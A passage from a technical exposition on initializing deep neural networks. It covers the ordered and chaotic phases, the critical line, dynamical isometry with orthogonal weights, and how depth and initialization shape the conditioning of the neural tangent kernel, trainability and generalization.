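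Comparing layers within one network can hide the problem. A weight's gradient is an entry of $\delta^l$ times an activity from the layer below. In a ReLU network of constant width without biases, the squared activity is multiplied by $\chi^{l-1}$ on the way up to layer $l$, and the squared $\delta$ by $\chi^{L-l}$ on the way back down. The combined factor is $\chi^{L-1}$ in every layer, so when $\chi<1$ all the weight gradients shrink together as the network gets deeper. Glorot and Bengio derived the same cancellation for nearly linear networks, after noticing with surprise that weight gradients had about the same size in every layer.

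### Glorot and Bengio's compromise

When neighboring layers differ in width, no single variance can preserve both the signal and the gradient. A unit in the upper layer adds up $N_{\text{in}}$ terms on the way up, while a unit in the lower layer adds up $N_{\text{out}}$ terms on the way down. In the nearly linear range of tanh, preserving the signal requires a weight variance of $1/N_{\text{in}}$, and preserving the gradient requires $1/N_{\text{out}}$. Glorot and Bengio proposed

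$$\frac{2}{N_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}}}.$$

With equal widths, this satisfies both conditions. For a layer with 400 inputs and 100 outputs, it multiplies the squared signal by 1.6 and the squared gradient by 0.4.

The compromise can be worse than either condition alone. If the widths alternate between 400 and 100, so do the factors 1.6 and 0.4, and both the signal and the gradient lose 36% of their squared size every two layers. Over 20 layers, about 1% remains. With $1/N_{\text{in}}$ throughout, the signal is stable, and the gradient is multiplied by 1/4 and then by 4, so it returns to its original size every two layers. He and colleagues point out that, in general, the mismatches cancel along the network under either condition, leaving only a ratio of two layer widths that doesn't grow exponentially with depth.

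### Two inputs: order and chaos

A network must also keep different inputs apart. Let $q^l_{ab}$ be the average product of corresponding entries of $h^l$ for inputs $a$ and $b$. Once both signals have settled at $q^*$, their correlation is $c^l = q^l_{ab}/q^*$. The argument for a single input now gives

$$c^l = \frac{1}{q^*}\left(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(u_a)\,\phi(u_b)\right] + \sigma_b^2\right),$$

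where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are Gaussian with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^{l-1}$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c=1$ is always a fixed point. Poole and colleagues showed that the slope of this map at $c=1$ is $\chi$. For two very similar inputs, each layer therefore multiplies $1-c$ by $\chi$. The same factor governs gradients because a small difference on the way up and an error on the way down both pass through the same weights and derivatives.

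In a tanh network, $\chi$ separates two phases:

- In the **ordered phase**, $\chi<1$. All inputs become more and more alike with depth, and gradients vanish.
- In the **chaotic phase**, $\chi>1$. Nearly identical inputs drift apart until every pair has the same correlation $c^*<1$, and gradients explode.

The **critical line**, where $\chi=1$, separates the two phases in the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. For ReLU, it reduces to the single point $\sigma_w^2=2$, $\sigma_b^2=0$, which is He initialization.

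Chaos also destroys information, because a deep enough chaotic network maps similar and dissimilar pairs to equally dissimilar outputs. In both phases, the correlation approaches its limit roughly as $e^{-l/\xi_c}$, where $\xi_c$ is the depth scale for telling inputs apart. In the ordered phase,

$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\log\chi}.$$

In the chaotic phase, the slope of the map at $c^*$ replaces $\chi$. Evaluating the formulas for tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ gives:

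| $\sigma_w^2$ | $\chi$ | Squared gradient after 100 layers | $\xi_c$ in layers | $6\,\xi_c$ in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | $10^{-12}$ | 3.6 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 16 | 95 |
| 1.7 | 0.986 | 0.26 | 73 | 440 |
| 1.76 | 1 | 1 | infinite | no limit |

At $\sigma_w^2=2.5$, in the chaotic phase, $\chi$ is about 1.13, and the squared gradient grows about 280,000-fold over 100 layers.

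### Predicted and actual trainable depth

In 2016, Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether $\xi_c$ limits trainable depth. They trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4. Networks up to about $6\,\xi_c$ deep were trainable, and the successful networks reached 100% training accuracy. The depth limit held for both datasets, for runs of 200 to 14,000 steps, and for both SGD and RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. The researchers found the factor of six empirically and had no explanation for it.

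Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) later extended the pattern to greater depths in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*. They trained networks of width 300 on part of MNIST for ten epochs (passes through the data). As depth increased from 200 to 500 layers, the range of initial variances that gave high training accuracy steadily narrowed.

The benefit of critical initialization can depend on the optimizer. Sundberg and Furnstahl (2025), in *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, trained a simple feedforward network to predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei. With SGD, critical initialization worked best, as predicted. An adaptive optimizer did somewhat better without any tuning of the initialization.

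### Vanishing gradients or vanishing differences?

In the ordered phase, gradients and differences between inputs shrink at the same rate. At a depth of $6\,\xi_c$, both the squared gradient and $1-c$ have fallen by a factor of about 400. Either could cause training to fail, so the $6\,\xi_c$ rule alone doesn't explain the failure.

The RMSProp result suggests that the limit comes from lost differences between inputs. RMSProp divides by the recent gradient size, which largely cancels a uniform shrinkage, but the limit stayed in about the same place. This division cannot restore a difference between two inputs that has disappeared by the upper layers.

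Schoenholz and colleagues obtained more direct evidence with dropout, which sets a random selection of activities to zero at each training step. Even two copies of the same input then come out different, because dropout removes different activities from each, so $c=1$ is no longer a fixed point and $\xi_c$ is finite for every $\sigma_w^2$. Dropout affects gradient size only as a slightly larger weight variance would, so a suitable $\sigma_w^2$ can still keep gradients stable. Dropping just 1% of the activities limited the trainable depth on MNIST to about 100 layers, and $\xi_c$ predicted the trainable region well. Vanishing gradients can't explain a limit at settings where gradients are stable, but the noise that dropout adds to every update may have contributed.

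When all inputs have similar representations in the upper layers, their gradients are similar too, which makes the tangent kernel nearly singular. The deep classifier that gave every input the same output was an extreme case.

### Large differences shrink even when $\chi=1$

The factor $\chi$ describes only inputs that are almost identical. Zhang and Yu (2021), in *Variability of Artificial Neural Networks*, make this precise with two matrix products. The product that carries gradients contains the slope $\phi'(h)$ at one input. The product that carries the difference between two inputs contains the average slope between them,

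$$\frac{\phi(h_a)-\phi(h_b)}{h_a-h_b}.$$

The products agree only in the limit of identical inputs, so a network can preserve tiny differences while it compresses larger ones.

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the rate for smooth activation functions. On the critical line, with $\varepsilon = 1-c$,

$$\varepsilon_l \approx \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1+k\,\varepsilon_0\,l}, \qquad k=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\,q^*\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi''\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,u\right)^2\right].$$

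For tanh at $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, $k$ is about 0.16. If two pairs of inputs start with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and 0.05, then after 100 layers $\varepsilon$ is about 0.055 for the first pair and 0.028 for the second, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 2.

In simulations of random tanh networks, Caesar found that information about input similarity began to fall once $kL$ reached about 2. With $k=0.16$, that happens after 12 layers. The rule of Schoenholz and colleagues held for networks of up to 300 layers at the same bias variance, so this threshold can't be a hard limit on trainability. It seems more useful as a guide to where on the critical line networks train best. A smaller $q^*$ keeps the signal in the nearly linear part of tanh and slows the compression.

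*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that, for a class of activation functions that includes tanh, when width goes to infinity and then depth does, the output correlation can retain a real dependence on the input correlation only at a single critical point. For tanh, this point is $\sigma_w^2=1$ with no biases. Caesar's formulas suggest that this is because the signal there fades as $1/(2l)$, so $k$ falls in proportion to $1/l^2$ and the total compression stays finite however many layers follow.

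ReLU cannot avoid the compression by changing its signal size. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the infinite-width recursion for the angle $\theta$ between two inputs under He's initialization:

$$\cos\theta_{l+1} = \frac{\sin\theta_l + (\pi-\theta_l)\cos\theta_l}{\pi}.$$

The angle between two perpendicular inputs shrinks to 71° after one layer, 29° after ten, 18° after twenty and 5° after a hundred, while the average squared gradient stays constant. The angle shrinks faster in networks of finite width.

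Jakub and Nica also calculated the final angle for 45 ReLU architectures from their depths and widths alone, then trained each one ten times on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy. However, each run lasted only one epoch. Small angles also tend to occur in deep, narrow networks, and this depth and narrowness may hinder training in other ways.

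Caesar's training runs compared initializations at a fixed depth and width. The networks had width 64, with no normalization or skip connections, and were trained on MNIST using SGD with momentum. Caesar chose each learning rate from three candidates, then trained 100 networks per setting for two epochs.

| Initialization | $\chi$ | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers | Networks reaching 85% training accuracy, 96 layers |
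|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, PyTorch default | 1/3 | 11% | 11% | none |
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2=1$ | 1 | 94% | 71% | 10 of 100 |
| tanh, He ($\sigma_w^2=2$) | 1.1 | 94% | 57% | none |
| tanh, critical line with $q^*$ chosen for the depth | 1 | 95% | 89% | 88 of 100 |
| ReLU, He | 1 | 91% | 49% | none |

With PyTorch's default initialization, tanh networks stayed at chance level even with 32 layers. At 96 layers, $\chi=1$ was far from sufficient for successful training. Among the three initializations with $\chi=1$, the number of networks that reached 85% training accuracy ranged from 0 to 88.

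The second row is the point that Combette and colleagues single out, where input correlations survive best in theory. It trained poorly here because the network is deep for its width (96 layers at width 64), so the typical signal fades faster than the infinite-width formula predicts. The best-performing networks also had a specially scaled first layer, and Caesar attributes part of the gain to it. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of losing differences between inputs, although the ReLU result is what that loss would produce.

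### Equal on average, unequal by direction

The factor $\chi$ is also an average over directions. Suppose the matrix that carries errors back through all the layers acts on 100 dimensions and has one singular value of 10 and 99 of zero. It preserves the squared length of a randomly oriented error on average, because $10^2/100=1$, but it removes all but one component of the error. Random layers are less extreme. For a single wide, square layer with Gaussian weights, $\sigma_w^2=1$ and no activation function, the squared singular values average 1 but range from nearly 0 to about 4. Multiplying many such layers widens the range. Combette and colleagues note that controlling the average in each layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the product of all the layers behaves well.

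## Dynamical isometry: keeping every singular value near one

The input-output Jacobian of a network with $L$ layers is the product

$$R = D^L W^L \cdots D^1 W^1,$$

and backpropagation multiplies the output error by its transpose. Setting $\chi=1$ fixes only the average of the squared singular values of $R$. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values stay close to 1. Then $R$ hardly changes the length of any vector or the angle between any two.

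### Gaussian and orthogonal weights in a linear network

In a linear network, every $D^l$ is the identity matrix, so $R$ is a product of weight matrices. We consider square Gaussian layers with $\sigma_w^2=1$. For one layer, the squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Ge, Liang and colleagues (2021) review in *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications*. The values below for more layers come from the infinite-width distribution derived in the next subsection.

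| Gaussian layers | Mean squared singular value | Largest singular value | Median singular value | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.033 | 15% |
| 100 | 1 | 16.5 | $9\times10^{-16}$ | 3% |

After ten layers, half of the singular directions have shrunk at least 30-fold, and a few strongly stretched ones keep the average at 1.

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves all lengths. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so if every weight matrix is orthogonal, the singular values of their product all equal 1 at any depth.

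### Obtaining the whole distribution

In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) also calculated the distribution for nonlinear networks. They used free probability, a theory of large random matrices. Roughly, two such matrices are freely independent if the special directions of one are unrelated to those of the other. The spectrum of their product then depends only on their separate spectra.

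The calculation replaces each spectrum with a function called the S-transform. If $m_k$ is the average $k$-th power of a matrix's squared singular values, define

$$\psi(x)=\frac{m_1}{x}+\frac{m_2}{x^2}+\cdots, \qquad S(t)=\frac{1+t}{t\,\psi^{-1}(t)},$$

where $\psi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. The S-transform of a product of freely independent matrices is the product of their S-transforms. Pennington and colleagues assume that the signal has settled at its fixed size $q^*$, so all layers have the same distribution of slopes, and that the slopes are freely independent of the weights. The S-transform for the whole network is then

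$$S_R(t)=\left(S_W(t)\,S_D(t)\right)^L,$$

and reversing the definitions turns it back into a distribution. The predictions closely matched simulated networks of width 1,000.

For a linear Gaussian network, $S_W=1/(1+t)$ and $S_D=1$, which gives

$$\psi^{-1}(t)=\frac{(1+t)^{L+1}}{t}.$$

Above the largest squared singular value, $\psi(x)$ decreases smoothly, so its inverse must decrease too. The distribution therefore ends where $\psi^{-1}$ stops decreasing, at $t=1/L$. Inserting this value gives

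$$s_{\max}^2=\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}\approx eL.$$

The largest singular value itself grows like $\sqrt L$. (The paper's discussion calls its growth linear, but the formula gives linear growth only for the square.)

If each layer's squared singular values have mean 1, their variances add when the layers are multiplied. This is because the S-transform for variance $v$ starts as $1-vt$, and multiplying two such series gives one that starts as $1-(v_1+v_2)t$. A Gaussian layer has $v=1$, so a product of $L$ of them has variance $L$. For ten layers the variance is 10, whereas the product of ten independent random numbers, each with mean 1 and variance 1, has variance 1,023.

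### Why ReLU fails and tanh can succeed

In a nonlinear network on the critical line, each layer's variance is the sum of a contribution from the weights and one from the activation function. The weights contribute 1 if they are Gaussian and 0 if they are orthogonal. The activation function contributes the variance of the squared slopes $\phi'(h)^2$ divided by the square of their mean.

| Network | From weights, per layer | From activation, per layer | Total for 200 layers |
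|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| tanh with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$, orthogonal | 0 | 0.004 | 0.9 |
| tanh with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$, Gaussian | 1 | 0.004 | 201 |

Half the units in a ReLU layer have slope 0 and half have slope 1. With orthogonal weights and $\sigma_w^2=2$, half of the layer's squared singular values are 0 and half are 2. Their mean is the desired 1, but their variance is also 1. Shrinking the signal doesn't reduce this variance, because a ReLU unit's slope depends only on the sign of its input.

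Deep tanh networks achieve isometry by starting out almost linear, since the slope of tanh is close to 1 for small inputs. Moving along the critical line towards $\sigma_w^2=1$ makes $q^*$ smaller and keeps more units in this range. At $\sigma_w^2=1.05$, $q^*$ is about 0.026, so a typical input to a unit is 0.16 in size, where tanh is within 1% of a straight line. The activation adds roughly $8(q^*)^2$ to the variance per layer, so $q^*$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt L$ to keep the total over $L$ layers constant.

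The same approach works for other activation functions. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, showed that smoothed versions of ReLU can reach isometry, and so can the shifted version $\max(h+\tfrac12,0)-\tfrac12$, which has slope 1 around zero. They also proved that, for activation functions with slope 1 at zero, only orthogonal random weight matrices keep the distribution of singular values stable as depth grows, because the activation function cannot undo the spread that other weights introduce.

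### Training 200-layer networks

In 2017, Pennington and colleagues tested whether isometry speeds up training. They trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of width 400 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, using batches of 1,000 images. They compared tanh with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$, tanh with $\sigma_w^2=2$, and ReLU, each with Gaussian and orthogonal weights. All the networks started on the critical line. They searched for the best learning rate for each combination of network and optimizer, and averaged the results over 30 random starts.

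The nearly linear tanh network with orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Orthogonal weights had a clear advantage over Gaussian ones only in the nearly linear tanh network, as the theory predicts. The ranking was the same for SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam. In the nearly linear network, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights affected speed much more than the choice of optimizer. Adaptive optimizers therefore did not make up for poor conditioning, probably because they rescale each parameter separately, whereas the badly scaled directions mix many parameters.

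Comparing tanh with ReLU doesn't isolate the effect of isometry, because a small $q^*$ also slows the loss of differences between inputs. Comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights in the same tanh network isolates it better, since both give the same signal size and correlations between inputs in the infinite-width limit.

The speed measurements also concern early learning, since training time was the number of steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. By this measure, the shortest training time for orthogonal tanh networks grew like $\sqrt L$, and the best learning rate shrank like $1/L$. A small but nonzero $q^*$ gave faster learning and higher test accuracy than perfect isometry.

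### Convolutional networks with 10,000 layers

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Its tanh networks had no skip connections or batch normalization (which rescales activities during training). They had three layers that reduced the image size, followed by up to 10,000 layers of 3-by-3 filters.

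One experiment compared Gaussian and orthogonal filters with the same weight variance in a 4,000-layer network trained on MNIST. With Gaussian filters, training and test accuracy were both still below 60% after 90,000 steps. With orthogonal filters, test accuracy passed 60% within one epoch and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

Orthogonality alone did not stop test accuracy from falling with depth on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers from orthogonal filters, and all reached 100% training accuracy except the deepest, which they stopped early. The theory suggests that test accuracy fell because each filter averages over neighboring positions, so only very uniform spatial patterns survive many layers.

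To prevent this, "Delta-Orthogonal" initialization places an orthogonal matrix at the center of each filter and sets all the filter's other weights to zero. With it, 10,000-layer networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Training took about as many epochs at 1,250 layers as at 10,000, but test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network without the early reduction in image size reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

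### ReLU networks that start linear, and a function that folds

The result that ReLU networks cannot reach isometry assumes that a layer's weights have no special structure. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, avoided the problem by letting weights start out equal or opposite to one another. If ReLU units come in pairs with inputs $h$ and $-h$, the next layer can subtract one output from the other and recover the signal exactly:

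$$\max(h,0)-\max(-h,0)=h.$$

The network therefore starts out exactly linear, and orthogonal weights in the shared blocks make it isometric. Training can then change the paired weights separately and make the network nonlinear.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this initialization consistently beat He initialization, whether the shared blocks were orthogonal or Gaussian. With Gaussian blocks, the network starts as a linear Gaussian network, which is not isometric. At least part of the gain must therefore come from something other than isometry, perhaps from preserving differences between inputs.

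It is also possible to have isometry without being nearly linear. Richemond and Guo (2019), in *Static Activation Function Normalization*, proposed the "tilted ReLU"

$$\phi(h)=|h|-\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The activation function's slope is always 1 or −1, so with orthogonal weights the input-output Jacobian is exactly orthogonal at any depth. In CIFAR-10 experiments, fully connected networks with this function trained at up to 60 layers, while ordinary ReLU networks stopped converging at around 30.

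That comparison is probably weak evidence about isometry. Richemond and Guo describe a setup with $\sigma_w^2=1$, which gives $\chi=1$ for the tilted ReLU but only ½ for ordinary ReLU. A 30-layer ReLU network trained by He and colleagues stalled under the same condition, so vanishing gradients could explain the difference. The tilted ReLU also maps positive and negative values to the same outputs. Although its Jacobian is perfectly isometric, it shrinks small angles between inputs about twice as fast as a critical ReLU layer, according to the infinite-width recursion.

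### No speed-up in the lazy regime

Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, proved that orthogonal and Gaussian initial weights give the same tangent kernel as width goes to infinity at fixed depth. The kernel also stays constant during training in both cases, so orthogonal weights cannot speed up training in this limit. In experiments with small learning rates, the two initializations gave nearly the same training curves for a five-layer tanh network of width 800 and for a nine-layer ReLU network of width 1,600.

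They then trained nearly linear tanh networks of 50 to 200 layers on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Networks with orthogonal weights learned faster, and the advantage grew with the learning rate and with depth.

A calculation for linear networks helps reconcile the two results. Put a random output layer with a few outputs on top of $l$ layers of width $N$. The contribution of the bottom layer to the structure matrix is proportional to

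$$r_i^\top R R^\top r_j,$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the weight vectors of two outputs and $R$ is now the product of the $l$ layers. With entries of variance $1/N$, the diagonal terms average 1. The off-diagonal terms have a typical size of $\sqrt{(l+1)/N}$ for Gaussian layers and $1/\sqrt N$ for orthogonal ones. At width 400 and $l=200$, these are 0.71 and 0.05. Gaussian weights therefore make the outputs' gradients overlap much more at this size, but both overlaps vanish as $N$ grows. In the limit, only the mean squared singular value matters, and it is the same for both.

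Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that, for deep linear networks, the width that guarantees efficient training doesn't depend on depth when the weights are orthogonal, but grows in proportion to depth when they are Gaussian.

### What isometry implies for the structure matrix

With isometry, every $J_lJ_l^\top$ in the layer formula for the structure matrix is close to the identity matrix. If the mean squared activity $q$ is the same in every layer and there are no biases, then

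$$A_x\approx NqL\,I.$$

The condition number is close to 1, but the eigenvalues grow with depth.

Hayase and Karakida (2020), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, proved a precise version for networks that have as many outputs as hidden units and use a piecewise linear version of tanh that is flat for large inputs. If a fraction $\varepsilon/L$ of the units in each layer is on the flat part, then a fraction of about $1-\varepsilon$ of the eigenvalues of $A_x/N$ equals the largest eigenvalue, which is close to $qL$.

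With the loss divided by $N$, the learning rate for single-example updates must therefore stay below about $2/(qL)$. Hayase and Karakida tested this on 500 images each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, scaled so that $q=1$. Over a range of depths, accuracy collapsed at learning rates close to the predicted limit of $2/L$. This limit is also consistent with the 2017 experiments, where the best learning rate scaled as $1/L$.

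These results concern one example at a time. A linear network with orthogonal weights and no biases shows how little they may imply about the full tangent kernel. Its block for examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$K_{ij}=L\,(x_i\cdot x_j)\,I.$$

Every structure matrix is a multiple of the identity, but the kernel has the same condition number as the matrix of inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$. For two inputs of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99, this condition number is 199 at every depth. If there are more examples than input dimensions, the kernel is singular.

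In numerical experiments on nonlinear networks, Hayase and Karakida compared the full kernel with its diagonal blocks. The largest eigenvalues were on the same scale when there were few examples, but not when there were many. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) gives a similar result for deep ReLU networks. When the kernel is divided by the number of examples, its mean eigenvalue does not depend on that number, but its largest eigenvalue does. With many examples, most eigenvalues are therefore small compared with the largest.

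## The tangent kernel's spectrum in very deep, very wide networks

The tangent kernel of a very wide network is nearly the same for every random draw of the weights, and a recursion over the layers gives its entries at any depth. The kernel is best conditioned when gradients explode, so exploding gradients need not ruin training if the step size is small enough.

### Building the kernel one layer at a time

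Take a network with one output. Write each weight as $\sigma_w/\sqrt N$ times a standard Gaussian parameter, and each bias as $\sigma_b$ times another. The outputs are the same as before, but the gradients with respect to these parameters give a kernel that stays finite as $N$ grows. (For ordinary weights the kernel is roughly $N$ times larger, and the step sizes are smaller to match.)

Let $p^l_{ab}$ be the kernel entry for inputs $a$ and $b$ in a network that ends at layer $l$. Adding a layer gives

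$$p^{l+1}_{ab} = q^{l+1}_{ab} + \chi^l_{ab}\,p^l_{ab}, \qquad \chi^l_{ab} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(u_a)\,\phi'(u_b)\right],$$

starting from $p^1_{ab}=q^1_{ab}$. The term $q^{l+1}_{ab}$ comes from the new layer's own parameters. As in the layer formula, it combines the product of the two inputs' activities with a bias term, here scaled by $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The older parameters act through the new layer's weights and the slopes $\phi'$, which multiply their contribution by $\chi^l_{ab}$.

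Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, followed this recursion to large depths for tanh and the similar function erf. They scaled the inputs so that the signal has its fixed size $q^*$ in every layer. On the diagonal, the multiplier is then the per-layer gradient factor $\chi$, and

$$p^L = q^*\left(1+\chi+\cdots+\chi^{L-1}\right).$$

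The off-diagonal entries all approach a common value $p_{ab}$. A matrix with $p$ on the diagonal and $p_{ab}$ everywhere else has the eigenvalue $p+(n-1)p_{ab}$ along the constant vector $(1,\dots,1)$ and $p-p_{ab}$ in all other directions. Its condition number is therefore

$$\kappa = 1+\frac{n\,p_{ab}}{p-p_{ab}}.$$

### Three limits

In the ordered phase, where $\chi<1$, the diagonal and off-diagonal entries both approach $q^*/(1-\chi)$. The gap between them shrinks like $L\chi^L$, so the condition number grows like $\chi^{-L}/L$. For the tanh network with $\chi=0.76$ in the earlier table, going from 25 to 50 layers multiplies the condition number by several hundred. Gradient descent still fits the average label quickly, but the time it needs to fit differences between examples grows exponentially with depth.

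In the chaotic phase, where $\chi>1$, the diagonal grows like $\chi^L$. The off-diagonal entries stay finite because the multiplier for distinct inputs settles at a value $\chi_*$ below 1. The kernel therefore approaches a growing multiple of the identity matrix, and its condition number $\kappa$ tends to 1. This takes more layers when there are more examples, since $\kappa-1$ is roughly $n\,p_{ab}/p^L$. With $\chi=1.13$, going from 20 examples to 50,000 adds about 60 layers to the depth needed to reach a given $\kappa$.

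On the critical line, $p^L=q^*L$. The off-diagonal entries also grow in proportion to depth, but more slowly. For smooth activation functions, the difference $1-c$ between two inputs shrinks like $1/(kl)$, and the slope of the correlation map, which equals the multiplier, is about $1-2/l$. Substituting $p^l_{ab}=\alpha\,q^*l$ into the recursion gives

$$\alpha(l+1)=1+\left(1-\tfrac2l\right)\alpha l,$$

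so $\alpha=1/3$. The limiting matrix is

$$\frac{K}{q^*L}\;\to\;\tfrac23\,I+\tfrac13\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the constant vector. Its eigenvalues are $(n+2)/3$ and $2/3$, and the condition number tends to $(n+2)/2$. For 20 examples, this is 11.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that critical networks are trainable at any depth, but the limit that the kernel's condition number approaches with depth grows with the dataset. For 50,000 examples the limit is 25,001, so training at half the largest stable step size takes about 115,000 steps to shrink the slowest-decaying errors a hundredfold. The constant eigenvector causes all of this ill-conditioning.

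Training every layer keeps the critical kernel well conditioned because the inputs are still distinct in the lower layers. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, the relevant matrix contains the products of the last layer's activities, and its condition number grows in proportion to $L$ on the critical line. In the earlier tanh example, $1-c$ fell from 0.5 to about 0.055 over 100 layers, so for 20 such inputs this condition number would be about 345.

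The general step-size limit $2n/\lambda_{\max}(K)$ now gives a different rule for each phase. The table shows the leading behavior at large $L$.

| Phase | Largest eigenvalue | Other eigenvalues | Condition number | Step size must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | $nq^*/(1-\chi)$ | shrink like $L\chi^L$ | grows like $\chi^{-L}/L$ | $2(1-\chi)/q^*$ |
| Critical | $(n+2)q^*L/3$ | $2q^*L/3$ | $(n+2)/2$ | about $6/(q^*L)$ |
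| Chaotic | $q^*\chi^L/(\chi-1)$ | nearly the same | 1 | $2n(\chi-1)/(q^*\chi^L)$ |

Xiao and colleagues tested the step-size rule on ten-layer networks with various weight variances. Training failed once the step size exceeded twice their stated limit, which is $2/\lambda_{\max}$ for a loss summed over examples. They consider this result consistent with the rule. A different constant in the definition of the loss could explain the factor of two.

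### A Gaussian kernel with a wide or narrow bandwidth

A simpler kernel shows the same extremes. Xiao and colleagues use

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. They let $h$ grow like $2^l$ to imitate the ordered phase and shrink like $1/l$ to imitate the chaotic phase.

Suppose we fit the kernel model to two training points on a line, one at 0 with label 1 and one at 1 with label −1, and use it to predict the label at ¼.

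| Bandwidth $h$ | Kernel entry for the two points | Condition number | Prediction at ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 2,048 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Gradient descent takes thousands of steps to fit the two labels with the wide bandwidth, but it learns a sensible straight line between them. With the narrow bandwidth, it fits both labels almost at once but predicts nearly zero everywhere else.

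### Memorization against generalization

An infinitely wide network behaves like such a kernel model. After training to zero squared error, its average prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,K^{-1}y,$$

where $K(x,X)$ holds the kernel entries between $x$ and the training inputs, and $y$ holds the labels, shifted to average zero.

In the chaotic phase, $K^{-1}$ shrinks as the diagonal of $K$ grows. For a new input $x$, $K(x,X)$ contains only off-diagonal entries, which don't grow to compensate. The predictions for all new inputs therefore fall to zero like $L(\chi_*/\chi)^L$, even though the network memorizes its training set. Xiao and colleagues compare the network to a hash function, which gives similar inputs unrelated codes.

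In the ordered phase, the kernel is a constant matrix plus a small data-dependent part that shrinks like $L\chi^L$. The factor $L\chi^L$ appears in both $K(x,X)$ and $K$, so it cancels in the prediction. The prediction's limit at large depth still depends on the inputs, and a network of any depth could generalize if it could be trained to completion.

On the critical line, predictions shrink only as $1/L$, which fits the earlier finding that critical convolutional networks with 10,000 layers could still generalize.

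*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that, for fully connected networks in the lazy regime, the kernels of deeper networks share the spectral properties of shallower ones. This suggests that depth alone does not improve generalization in these networks, even when they avoid the chaotic phase.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xiao and colleagues looked for this conflict in finite-width convolutional networks. They trained the networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 400 combinations of depth and weight variance, using SGD with a batch size of 256. For each combination, they set the step size to a tenth of $2/\lambda_{\max}$.

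Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10%, the level of guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth while generalization improved. The depth scale $-1/\log\chi$ tracked where training failed in the ordered phase, and $-1/\log(\chi_*/\chi)$ tracked where generalization failed in the chaotic phase. The predicted limits on generalization also held in all of the further calculations with the infinite-width formula, which used 8,000 training images, nine bias variances and depths of up to 100 layers.

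Choosing a separate step size for each network matters because the largest stable step varies so much. At $\chi=1.13$ and 100 layers, it is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than in a shallow network. With an ordinary step size, training would diverge, which may be why Schoenholz and colleagues found a limit on trainable depth in the chaotic phase as well.

### Pooling and dropout

The convolutional networks in the training experiment had no pooling and passed the activities at all positions to the output layer separately. At large depth, their kernel is almost the same as a fully connected network's, because differences between positions disappear.

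Global average pooling instead averages over all $s$ positions before the output layer, so the kernel becomes an average over all $s^2$ pairs of positions. Only $s$ of these pairs match a position with itself, which divides the gap between diagonal and off-diagonal entries by $s$. On the critical line, the condition number rises from $(n+2)/2$ to $(ns+2)/2$. For $n = 20$ images of 6 by 6 pixels ($s = 36$), it rises from 11 to 361. The exact kernels Xiao and colleagues computed agreed with both formulas.

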